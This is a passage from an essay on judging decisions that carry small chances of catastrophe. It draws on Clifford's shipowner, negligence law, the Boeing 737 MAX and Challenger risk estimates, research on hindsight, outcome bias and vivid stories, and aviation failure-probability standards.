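The English mathematician W. K. Clifford separated luck from judgement in his 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief*. In his example, a shipowner is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that was never very sturdy and has often needed repairs. He suspects that he should pay for an expensive overhaul. But he reminds himself that the ship has survived many voyages and storms, puts his trust in Providence and talks himself out of his doubts. The ship sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money.

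Clifford held the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths. The owner sincerely believed the ship was sound, but he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him."

Clifford then changed the ending so that the ship was sound and made this voyage and many others safely. He argued that the owner would be just as guilty and would merely have escaped discovery. The Prindle Institute (2020) calls this second argument more controversial. Many people would blame the owner more if the passengers drowned, but they can still agree that his *decision* was equally bad in both versions, since he had the same evidence each time.

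The past voyages the owner appealed to were weak evidence that the ship was safe. Even a ship with a 5% chance of sinking on each voyage has about a 21% chance of completing 30 safely, and this one was also getting older.

Clifford invented the owner, so he could tell readers what the man knew and how he formed his beliefs. After a real shipwreck, a court has to work this out from documents and witnesses.

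### How courts judge small risks

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) explain in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* that under American law, a plaintiff suing for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that he breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that the plaintiff suffered damage. The court must judge the breach by what the defendant knew or should have known beforehand, as Clifford would have wished. But because the plaintiff must also prove damage, nobody can sue a shipowner for negligence if his unsound ship returns safely.

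Standards can also change between the injury and the trial. *Ex-post right, ex-ante wrong* considers a doctor who harms a patient with a treatment that was negligent when she gave it but seems reasonable by the time of the trial. It argues that the law should still hold her liable, because her conduct was wrong when she acted.

The best-known test for a breach comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under this test, a defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution he failed to take, P is the probability of the injury and L is the size of the loss.

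Suppose a factory stores solvent next to a row of houses. A blast wall would cost £30,000 a year. Without one, there is a one-in-200 chance each year of an explosion that would do £10 million of damage. P × L is 0.005 × £10 million = £50,000. This is more than £30,000, so the factory is negligent if it does not build the wall. If the chance were one in 500, P × L would be only £20,000 and the factory could reasonably go without the wall.

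This assumes the wall would prevent all the damage. If it would prevent only half, it would save an average of £25,000 a year in the first case, which is less than it costs. P therefore has to mean how much the precaution would *reduce* the probability, just as Thornley's stranger in the alley has to be able to affect the coin.

Hand's formula is expected-loss reasoning, so it has no lower limit on probability. British judges dealt with small risks more directly in two cases.

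In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman in Manchester hit a cricket ball out of the ground and injured Bessie Stone, standing in the road outside her house. Players had hit balls into the road about six times in some 30 years. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the club was not negligent, because a reasonable person could disregard so small a risk. Lord Reid, one of the judges, said he would take account of how serious an injury might be, but not of how hard it would be to prevent. He said that if people could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

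*The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1966) arose from a fire in Sydney Harbour. A ship's crew let furnace oil spill into the water, and it drifted to a wharf where men were welding. The oil caught fire, and the blaze damaged two other ships. The trial judge found that the ship's engineer would have considered a fire possible, but only in very exceptional circumstances. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from Australia, held the ship's operators liable anyway. Lord Reid explained in the judgment that a reasonable person ignores a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the expense of removing it. Preventing the spill would have cost nothing and would have saved the oil.

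The rule in *Bolton* resembles a de minimis threshold, but *The Wagon Mound* adds that a small probability alone does not excuse someone who could have removed the danger at no expense. This fits premise 3 of the small-chance argument, which requires a safer course with a bearable burden. But neither case involved a catastrophe, and Lord Reid's remark about serious injuries suggests that he would have been less tolerant of the same chance of killing thousands.

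### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX airliner is an unusually good test case because, between its two crashes, its regulator made a numerical estimate of the danger. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had given too high a reading for the angle at which the wings met the air. In response, software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not regain control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had let Boeing leave MCAS out of the flight manual, so most pilots had never heard of it.

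On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to recover if the aircraft pushed its own nose down. FAA staff had mentioned MCAS in a draft of the directive but deleted the reference. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days later, after many had asked for information.

FAA engineers completed a risk analysis on 3 December, multiplying the expected number of malfunctions by the chance that each one ends in a crash. They assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports their estimate of 15.4 more crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the flaw. Any result above 0.02 required at least a directive, which the FAA had already issued.

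The MAX kept flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the deaths in the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

The FAA's projection of 15 crashes covered several decades and a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Koenig (2019) notes in *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix* that fewer than 400 were flying when the FAA grounded them, and the agency expected Boeing to correct the software by July 2019. The expected number of crashes before the correction was therefore only a small fraction of 15.

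The result also depended heavily on the assumption about pilots. If one response in 100 fails, a projection of 15.4 crashes implies about 1,540 malfunctions. If one in 10 failed, the same number of malfunctions would lead to 154 crashes. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that when he needed such a figure for a different aircraft problem, he asked several FAA pilots, got wildly different answers and settled on one in 100 as a reasonable average.

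Some evidence against the assumption already existed. MCAS had also malfunctioned on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, and that crew landed safely, so one of the two crews had lost control. If each crew had only a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one crash in two malfunctions would be 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. The FAA could fairly reply that neither crew had seen the directive, which was supposed to make later crews more reliable.

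In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that a pilot would recognize this kind of problem and react within four seconds. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents, but congressional investigators found no evidence that it had told the FAA. A single slow response can't establish a failure rate, but it was a good reason to test more pilots before relying on 99% of them to react in time.

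FAA officials defended the decision. Steve Dickson, who became head of the agency after the crashes, said that "immediate aggressive action" was under way, according to Aerospace America (2019). FlightGlobal reports that he told CNBC the analysis was meant to help decide how quickly Boeing had to correct MCAS. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told investigators that pilots were part of the system and that the agency relied on them to do certain things. Dickson also told Congress that the FAA had not really known the root cause of the first crash, but he later acknowledged in writing that it had known about the faulty sensor and MCAS's role.

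*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had continued to gamble with the public's safety after the first crash. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, had already accused the FAA of having "rolled the dice."

Dickson would not call the decision a mistake, but he admitted that it "did not achieve the result that it needed to achieve." By Clifford's standard that result is irrelevant, because the decision would have been just as good or bad if Boeing had corrected the software before anyone else died.

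The case against the FAA is strong even without the second crash. Its engineers understood how the flaw could bring down an aircraft, and the risk they calculated was 770 times the level that required a directive. The directive was supposed to protect passengers in the meantime, but nobody had good evidence that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly. In *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a National Academies committee found no apparent mechanism in the FAA's method for properly assessing crew reliability, and criticized the method for not quantifying uncertainty. According to the preface, the committee could not judge the MAX analysis itself because FAA managers refused to discuss it.

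The alternatives also have to be judged as they appeared in December 2018. On 27 November a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the correction might take about six weeks. It took much longer, so the US grounding lasted 20 months. Citing the full cost of those 20 months to excuse the FAA relies on hindsight, because officials who believed Boeing would have expected a much shorter and cheaper grounding.

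They also had cheaper options, such as simulator practice for an MCAS malfunction. In January 2019 Boeing was still proposing to train pilots with written material alone. To argue that the FAA had to ground every MAX immediately, a critic must show that the danger in the next few months outweighed the disruption. It is easier to show that the FAA should have demanded better training and tested its assumption about pilots, and the evidence for that was available before the second crash.

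### Feynman on the Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters, where rubber seals had stiffened in the cold. In an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and managers at NASA, the American space agency, gave the lower ones.

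Butterflies and Wheels' *The duty of inquiry* quotes Richard Feynman's calculation that, if the lowest estimate of the risk were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The post compares NASA's managers with Clifford's shipowner, since both took comfort in earlier successes.

Before the Challenger disaster, seals had eroded on earlier shuttle flights, and managers treated each safe return as a sign that the damage was acceptable. In one case, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode, so any erosion showed that something was wrong. He compared the managers' reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort before the next.

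Feynman also checked the estimates against other rockets. Solid-fuel rockets had failed 121 times in about 2,900 flights, or roughly one flight in 25. He thought great care might bring the rate below one in 100, but one in 1,000 was probably out of reach with the technology of the time. All of this was available before Challenger flew.

The loss of Challenger on the 25th shuttle mission was further evidence about the risk. If the chance of a loss was one in 100 per flight, the probability of 24 safe flights followed by a loss was 0.99^24 × 0.01, or about 0.8%. If the chance was one in 100,000, that probability was about 0.001%. The record therefore favoured the engineers' figure over the managers' by nearly 800 to 1. Someone who began with 99% credence in the managers' figure and 1% in the engineers' should have ended with about 89% in the engineers' figure. The 24 safe flights alone had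 favoured the managers' figure by less than 1.3 to 1.

This calculation supports premise 1, that the act carried a real chance of catastrophe, but a test pilot who understands a one-in-100 risk may still find it acceptable. Feynman thought the worst effect of NASA's exaggerated claims was that they encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as if the shuttle were as safe as an airliner. One of the dead was Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher. People who are told the risk is one in 100,000 have not agreed to a risk of one in 100, so the false figure weakens any defence based on their consent.

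The case against this particular launch is even stronger. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in such cold weather, and managers overruled them. Waiting for a warmer day would have delayed the launch but avoided the danger from the cold. We can conclude that this flight should have been delayed without settling whether a one-in-100 risk is acceptable in general.

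### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Readers who know that Challenger broke apart are poor judges of how obvious the danger was. Hindsight bias leads people to judge an event more foreseeable once they know it happened. Kamin and Rachlinski tested its effect on judgments of negligence by randomly assigning 76 Stanford undergraduates to hear different versions of the same story on tape, with slides.

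In the story, Duluth has built a drawbridge. In winter, ice or debris could lodge beneath it and cause a flood, which an operator could prevent by raising the bridge. Employing an operator through the winter would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. By Hand's formula, the city should hire the operator if the chance of a preventable flood is above 10% a year.

One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting and decided whether to hire the operator. The others heard that the city had not hired one, that a barge had lodged under the bridge during its first winter, and that a flooded bakery was suing. They had to decide whether the city had been negligent, using only what it could have known at the time. The judge also warned some of them about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have gone differently.

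| What participants heard | Decision against the city's choice | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A planning meeting, before any flood | 6 of 25 would hire the operator | 24% |
| A trial after the flood | 15 of 26 found the city negligent | 58% |
| The same trial, with a warning about hindsight | 14 of 25 found the city negligent | 56% |

Three-quarters of the people who did not know about the flood made the choice that most people at the trial called negligent. The judge's warning made almost no difference. The groups that knew about the flood also gave significantly higher estimates of the yearly chance of a flood.

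The experiment shows that knowing the outcome influenced people's judgments, but it doesn't show which group judged the risk correctly. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate a danger that has not yet struck. In this story, though, the records on balance supported the city. The river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years (about 8%) and had never risen as high as the new bridge. Unlike jurors, who discuss a case together, the students decided alone.

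A bad result can affect how people judge a decision even when they know the exact probabilities. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments that demonstrate this effect, called outcome bias. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition could have an operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The physician's decision to operate received an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

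Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether they should consider the outcome. Seven said no, but their ratings had shown the bias.

In medical cases, people might suspect that the doctor knew something more, so another experiment used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. A man turns down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated his choice 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

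The effect has held up in a much larger sample. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death, on the same scale from −3 to 3. *Consumer Evaluations of Decision Makers When Process Conflicts with Outcome* separated the same two influences as Clifford. It independently varied whether a dam manager's decision to hold back water was right given the chance of rain and whether heavy rain came, and it also found strong evidence of outcome bias.

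Baron and Hershey describe two legitimate ways to learn from outcomes. When nobody knows what the decision-maker knew, a bad outcome is some evidence that the decision was careless, and they give space-shuttle accidents as an example. An outcome can also teach people about the probabilities in similar cases, as Challenger's loss did. But once people know what information the decision-maker had, they learn nothing more about the quality of that decision from its outcome.

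The House committee mixed these up in one of its arguments. Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the MAX's certification complied with the regulations, and the committee replied that two crashes of a compliant aircraft in five months were clear evidence of a fundamentally flawed system. Two crashes with the same cause are strong evidence that the certified design was more dangerous than regulators had believed. The committee's evidence about the simulator test and the pilot assumption bears much more directly on the separate question of whether regulators could have known this beforehand.

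Since warnings seem to do little, Kamin and Rachlinski suggest making jurors write down how events could have turned out differently. Another proposal is to hold separate trials, so that the jury deciding whether someone was negligent hears as little as possible about the damage. In an inquiry, investigators could give the original documents to experts who don't know the outcome and ask what they would have done, though this would be nearly impossible for a disaster as famous as Challenger.

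### Warnings that did not come true

Even someone who judges each disaster fairly could get a false impression from studying only disasters. Baron and Hershey remark that people do not usually investigate decisions that turn out well. Investigators therefore search the files of failed projects, where they often find a memo from someone who predicted the failure, but they do not see similar memos from projects that succeeded.

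Suppose engineers work on 1,000 projects, and in 200 of them somebody warns of a fatal defect.

| | Ended in disaster | Ended safely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody gave a warning | 4 | 196 | 200 |
| Nobody gave a warning | 1 | 799 | 800 |

Only 4 of the 200 warnings, or 2%, came true. But inquiries into the five disasters would find an ignored warning in four of them, or 80%, so a newspaper reader might wrongly conclude that disaster is almost certain when a manager ignores such a warning.

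The warnings were still valuable. A project with a warning was 16 times as likely to end in disaster as a project without one (2% against 0.125%). If each disaster would kill 300 people, the expected loss from a project with a warning was 0.02 × 300 = 6 deaths, which would justify an expensive investigation. Counting the safe projects lowers the estimated risk from near-certainty to 2%, but the small-chance argument still holds at that figure.

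Selection affects the two main cases differently. The FAA told FlightGlobal that it regularly uses analyses like the one it made of the MAX. To find out how often alarming results come true, someone would have to collect all of them, including those for aircraft that kept flying without an accident. If many fleets with projections like the MAX's had flown safely until they were repaired, officials in December 2018 would have had some reason to expect the same of the MAX.

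But this would not justify the assumption that 99 pilots in 100 would react correctly, because that assumption was weak regardless of how other cases turned out. Feynman avoided much of the problem by calculating his one-in-25 failure rate from all solid-fuel rocket flights, including about 2,800 successes.

### What a record has to contain

A record of a real loss supports premise 1 if it contains evidence from before the loss: a known mechanism, a measured failure rate or an estimate with its reasons. A dated document is much better than a witness's memory, because hindsight affects what witnesses remember. The record also has to show who had the evidence. Boeing's simulator test counts heavily against Boeing, but against the FAA only to the extent that the agency should have asked for such tests or run its own.

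To assess premise 3, investigators need to identify the alternatives, establish what people could reasonably have expected each to cost, and estimate how much each would have lowered the risk.

Finally, the evidence has to include comparable decisions that ended well. Without them, nobody can tell whether a warning was a rare alarm or one of hundreds that engineers wrote that year. Records of these decisions can also reveal a danger before anyone dies. NASA had evidence of eroded seals from flights that returned safely, and a manager who took it seriously could have argued for stopping the launches before any loss. Near misses like these are the closest thing to an accident record that people can have for a catastrophe that would leave nobody to hold an inquiry.

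## How vivid stories change people's judgement of risk

Ball suspects that people who gasp at a 10% chance of extinction by AI are reacting to how easily they can picture it. Psychologists have studied such reactions since the 1970s, and their experiments suggest two effects. A vivid story may raise people's estimate of how likely a disaster is, which affects premise 1 of the small-chance argument. It may also make them care less about the estimate, so that they apply premise 4, the rule against taking "a chance of that size", without asking how large the chance is. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, names the second effect and distinguishes it from the first, though he admits that in practice it is often hard to tell which is occurring.

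### Imagining an event

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning then thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did, although neither group had learned anything new about the voters.

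In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ. In both experiments, Carroll also asked some students to explain the result they had imagined, but explaining it had no further effect. He attributed the effect of imagining to the availability heuristic, by which people judge how likely something is from how easily it comes to mind.

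If people do use this rule, an event should seem less likely to someone who tries to picture it and fails. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues found this for illness in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, first published in 1985). Most people can picture a week of headaches, for example, but not an inflamed liver.

Both findings are about premise 1, and together they mean that a story could correct an estimate as well as distort it. Suppose the yearly chance that a dam fails is 2%. A woman who lives below it has never been able to picture her valley under water and puts the chance at 0.1%. After watching a film about a flood, she puts it at 3%, which is much closer. But the film would have raised her estimate just as much if the true chance were one in a million, because nothing in it depended on the condition of her dam.

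### What people pay to avoid a shock

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, tested whether probability matters less when an outcome stirs strong feelings. They asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say what they would pay to avoid taking part. Other people answered the same question about a $20 penalty. Sunstein gives the median answers:

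| Outcome | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The amount people would pay to avoid the penalty rose 18-fold as its chance went from 1% to 99%, while the amount they would pay to avoid the shock rose by less than half. If avoiding a 99% chance of a shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance should be worth about 10 cents.

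Someone who reacts this way will reject a small chance of catastrophe almost as firmly as a near-certain one. Schell asked people to treat the risk of extinction in roughly this way, but he argued for it. A person moved only by the thought of the shock has accepted a very strict version of premise 4 without considering it.

Paying the $7 may still be reasonable. Sunstein describes experiments in which people waited through a countdown for a shock. Their bodies reacted more strongly beforehand when the shock was going to be stronger, but not when it was more likely. If people dread a 1% chance about as much as a 99% chance, they may be paying to escape the dread. The dread is a good reason to spare them the wait, but it doesn't make a 1% chance of harm almost as bad as a 99% chance.

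The evidence for the general theory is also weaker than it once looked. In another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Only 35% chose the kiss when they were sure to get their chosen prize, but 70% did when they had a 1% chance of getting it. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one failed replication. Among more than 7,000 people, 51% chose the kiss when the prize was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original result. The replication did not include the shock, so it doesn't test the figures in the table.

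In the shock experiment, the shock and the $20 loss may not have been equally bad. To address this, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, first asked 40 students at the University of Basel how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects of a drug. They then gave each student choices between drugs, and matching choices between money losses using the amounts that student had given.

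A student might be willing to pay 20 francs to avoid a fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. She could be asked to choose between a drug with a 15% chance of causing fever and one with a 10% chance of causing insomnia. The matching money choice would be between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25. In both choices, the expected losses are 0.15 × 20 = 3 francs and 0.10 × 25 = 2.5 francs, so someone who goes by expected loss would take the second option each time.

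The students chose the option with the better expected value in 61% of the money problems but only 49% of the drug problems. On average, they switched their choice between the two versions of a problem 46% of the time. Some switching is probably carelessness, since people rarely answer the same question identically twice. But when Pachur and colleagues fitted decision rules to the choices, they found that people more often compared the worst outcomes and ignored the probabilities when the outcomes were unpleasant side effects. A later study by the group tracked which information people looked at, and found that they also looked less at the probabilities when side effects were involved.

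Under the maximin rule, people compare options only by their worst outcomes. Gardiner would allow this only when people have no reliable probabilities, but these students had exact ones. Their choices therefore show how readily people use a precautionary rule when the conditions that could justify it are not met.

### Small risks without a story

Sunstein tested the effect of vivid description by asking 83 law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000, and for half the groups he described the cancer as "very gruesome and intensely painful".

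| Average payment | Risk of one in a million | Risk of one in 100,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | $71 | $194 | 173% |
| Gruesome description | $133 | $241 | 81% |

The students who read the gruesome description offered more overall and, as Sunstein had predicted, responded less to the tenfold increase in risk, but neither difference was statistically significant. The clearer result is that even the students who read the plain description offered less than three times as much to remove ten times the risk.

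People can be insensitive to large differences between small risks. Sunstein cites an insurance study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which people offered to pay about the same premium for risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in 10 million. Each person saw only one of these figures, which most people find hard to judge on its own, but some studies that showed people several risks side by side found a similar insensitivity.

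Experiments on insurance also suggest that people sort small risks into safe and unsafe. They will pay almost nothing to insure against a risk below a certain probability, and far more than the expected loss above it. This cutoff resembles a de minimis threshold, but a vivid description may be enough to move a risk above it. In one study, people offered more for flight insurance that covered terrorism than for flight insurance that covered every cause of loss, including terrorism.

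Frightening experiences don't always make people more cautious. Alempaki reports a series of experiments with more than 1,900 participants, in which recalling a good or bad experience beforehand had no systematic effect on the risks they took. To influence people's choices, the feeling may have to be about the outcome itself, as it is with a shock or cancer.

### Fear and benefits

Premise 2 compares the catastrophe with the act's ordinary benefits, and fear can affect how people judge both. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier experiment in which people who learned that a technology was riskier also judged it less beneficial, and people who learned that it was more beneficial judged it less risky. The original result held up in both of the paper's studies, and the paper reports a strong negative relationship between judged risks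 and judged benefits for all three technologies tested.

A reactor's electricity is no less useful because the reactor might melt down, although for some technologies higher risks may really go with lower benefits. A listener who thinks less of the electricity after hearing a frightening story about a meltdown has counted the danger twice, once as a possible loss and again as a smaller benefit. Anyone using a story to support premise 2 should therefore ask people to judge the benefits before they hear it.

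### One case against many

Sunstein quotes an interview from a study of how children and adolescents reason about risk. The interviewer describes an argument about seat belts. One girl in the argument has heard of a woman whose belt trapped her after her car fell into a lake. The young person being interviewed says people should wear belts because they reduce injuries in an accident. When reminded of the woman in the lake, the same person replies, "I don't think you should, in that case," and neither speaker mentions how often cars fall into lakes.

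Freling (2014) reports findings that adults do not necessarily rely on better evidence when more is at stake. It considers a choice between two medicines for preventing a disease, one favoured by hearsay and the other by rigorous statistics. A 2020 meta-analysis led by Traci Freling pooled many experiments comparing anecdotes with statistics. Anecdotes tended to be more persuasive when an issue involved a severe threat or people's own health, and statistics when it left people fairly calm. A possible catastrophe is a severe threat, so people judging premise 1 most need statistics but are also most likely to rely on a single striking case instead.

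People also seem to give more weight to alarming information in general. The economist W. Kip Viscusi told some people that industry estimated a risk as high and government estimated it as low, and told others the reverse. Both groups treated the higher estimate as more informative. Jonas wanted gloomy forecasts to take priority when people decide what to do, but he offered no argument for giving them priority when people decide what to believe, as Viscusi's participants did.

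### *The Day After*

Laboratory experiments use brief descriptions and small stakes. The largest test of a full-length disaster story came on 20 November 1983, when the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. About 100 million people watched, according to *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organized viewing parties because they expected the film to win support for their cause, and supporters of nuclear deterrence feared that it would.

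Both sides overestimated the film's effect. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, surveyed random national samples by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film. They found that it did not transform views of nuclear war or defence. The one surprising change was a rise in support for President Ronald Reagan, whose arms build-up the campaigners opposed.

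Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed the many studies of the film and reached a similar conclusion about policy. Fiske also found that the film had essentially no effect on how likely people thought a war was. It did change how they pictured the aftermath, making them more pessimistic about shelters, food, medical care and their own chances of survival. Before the film, most had described nuclear war in abstract terms and mentioned ruined buildings more than injured people, whereas survivors of Hiroshima spoke almost entirely of human suffering. The film therefore affected premise 2 by making a loss that people already considered terrible more concrete.

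Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, disagree on that last point. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and found that people's estimates of the probability of nuclear war had changed, along with their feelings about it. Many of the changes appeared among viewers and non-viewers alike. Schofield and Pavelchak credit the publicity around the film, but this kind of survey can't easily separate the effect of publicity from that of other news, such as the Soviet walkout from talks on missiles in Europe three days after the broadcast. The evidence that the film itself changed anyone's view of premise 1 is therefore weak.

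*The Day After* may also have had only a small effect on policy views because people had already heard so much about nuclear war. Overpeck notes that up to eight in 10 Americans supported a nuclear freeze by 1982, so there were few left to persuade. Powell, in a master's thesis, finds that expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were falling by the time the film appeared. A story about a less familiar danger might have more influence. The young and the politically inexperienced were especially likely to say they had learned a lot from the film.

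Fiske was more puzzled by how little people did about a danger they took seriously. In a Pittsburgh survey, people put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and most Americans did not expect to survive one. Yet few worried about it often, and most did nothing beyond telling pollsters that they supported a nuclear freeze. Antinuclear campaigners differed from other people mainly in that they thought about war more often and believed citizens could help prevent it. Survivalists, who stored food and built shelters, thought war was likely and survivable but not preventable.

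This suggests that many people who accepted premises 1 and 2 were unconvinced by premise 3, that some alternative lowers the chance of catastrophe with bearable drawbacks. The film may have strengthened this doubt. Schofield and Pavelchak found that after watching it, people felt less able to make a difference, though they were also more likely to say they intended to act. A story that shows only the catastrophe can leave its audience more frightened and less hopeful about preventing it.

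*The Day After* (Craig, 2023) recounts that President Reagan saw the film at Camp David a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Craig counts it among the events of that autumn that led Reagan to reverse his rhetoric and policy towards the Soviet Union. That same autumn, the Soviet Union also shot down a Korean airliner, and its military nearly mistook a NATO exercise for a first strike. The diary is good evidence that the film upset Reagan, but we can't tell from it what he would have done had he not seen the film.

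### Flying after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying. Sunstein observes that some people who refuse to fly after a crash admit that the risk is tiny, which suggests probability neglect more than a mistaken estimate. *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that people are often far more worried about terrorism than about ordinary risks that are statistically larger.

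Driving is one of those ordinary risks. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the following year because people drove instead of flying. If he is right, the travellers' mistake concerned premise 3. They vividly pictured the danger of flying but not of driving, so they did not notice that driving was more dangerous.

The estimate depends on how many people would have died on the roads anyway, and on why the extra deaths occurred. Jenny Su and her colleagues later proposed that stress made people drive more dangerously in the north-east, the region closest to the attacks. If so, the attacks still caused deaths on the roads, but avoiding flights was not the main reason. Staying on the ground was also not necessarily irrational. In the first weeks, nobody outside the terrorist group knew whether it had planned more hijackings, so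 earlier accident records were a poor guide to the risk of the next flight.

### What experience leaves out

Stories may make people give rare disasters too much weight, but Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found the opposite problem in 2004 among people who had no stories or stated odds. Participants learned about gambles by sampling the outcomes, and then made choices that gave rare events less weight than their probabilities warranted.

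A short record often contains no disaster, and this can reassure people, as the safe voyages reassured Clifford's shipowner. Sunstein notes that people who live on flood plains are far less likely to buy flood insurance if there has been no recent flood. After an earthquake, more people insure against earthquakes, and the number then falls steadily as their memories fade. A story about an old flood could help flood-plain residents by giving them an example that their own experience lacks.

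A story about a disaster leaves out the trials in which nothing went wrong, and whether it improves someone's judgement of the risk depends on how many it leaves out. Suppose someone has seen 20 safe trials and hears a vivid account of a disaster on another. If he treats the account as one more trial, he counts one disaster in 21, or nearly 5%. That is too high if the true rate is 1%, though arguably a better guide than his earlier count of zero. If the true rate is one in a million, his new figure is nearly 50,000 times too high.

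Sunstein advises governments to describe the worst case instead of quoting statistics when they want to raise concern about a genuine danger. This is probably effective, but someone must first establish that the danger is genuine, which the description can't do.

Giving people the missing numbers afterwards helps only partly. Peter Sandman and colleagues gave people information about radiation from nuclear waste, which tends to cause outrage, or from radon, which tends not to. When the two risks were identical, people still found the nuclear waste much more threatening, and outrage had almost as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Showing people how the risk compared with normal levels reduced the effect of outrage, but only to that of about a 2,000-fold difference.

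## How aviation decides which failures are acceptable

Before anyone builds an aircraft, aviation regulators specify how often each kind of failure may happen, so engineers know how reliable a part such as the rudder must be. The worse the effect of a failure, the rarer it must be. This rule is a numerical version of premise 4, that nobody may take a chance of a given size when a bearable alternative exists.

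### Severity grades and probability terms

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one way airliner manufacturers can comply with the American version of the rule. The rule applies to failure conditions, which are the effects of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in or near it. For example, a burst hydraulic pipe is a failure, and the loss of rudder control it could cause is a failure condition. The FAA grades these conditions by severity and limits how probable each grade may be.

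| Severity | Typical effect | Must be no more frequent than | Upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience, such as a dead entertainment screen | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | Probable | 10^-3 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 10^-7 |
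| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10^-9, or one in a billion |

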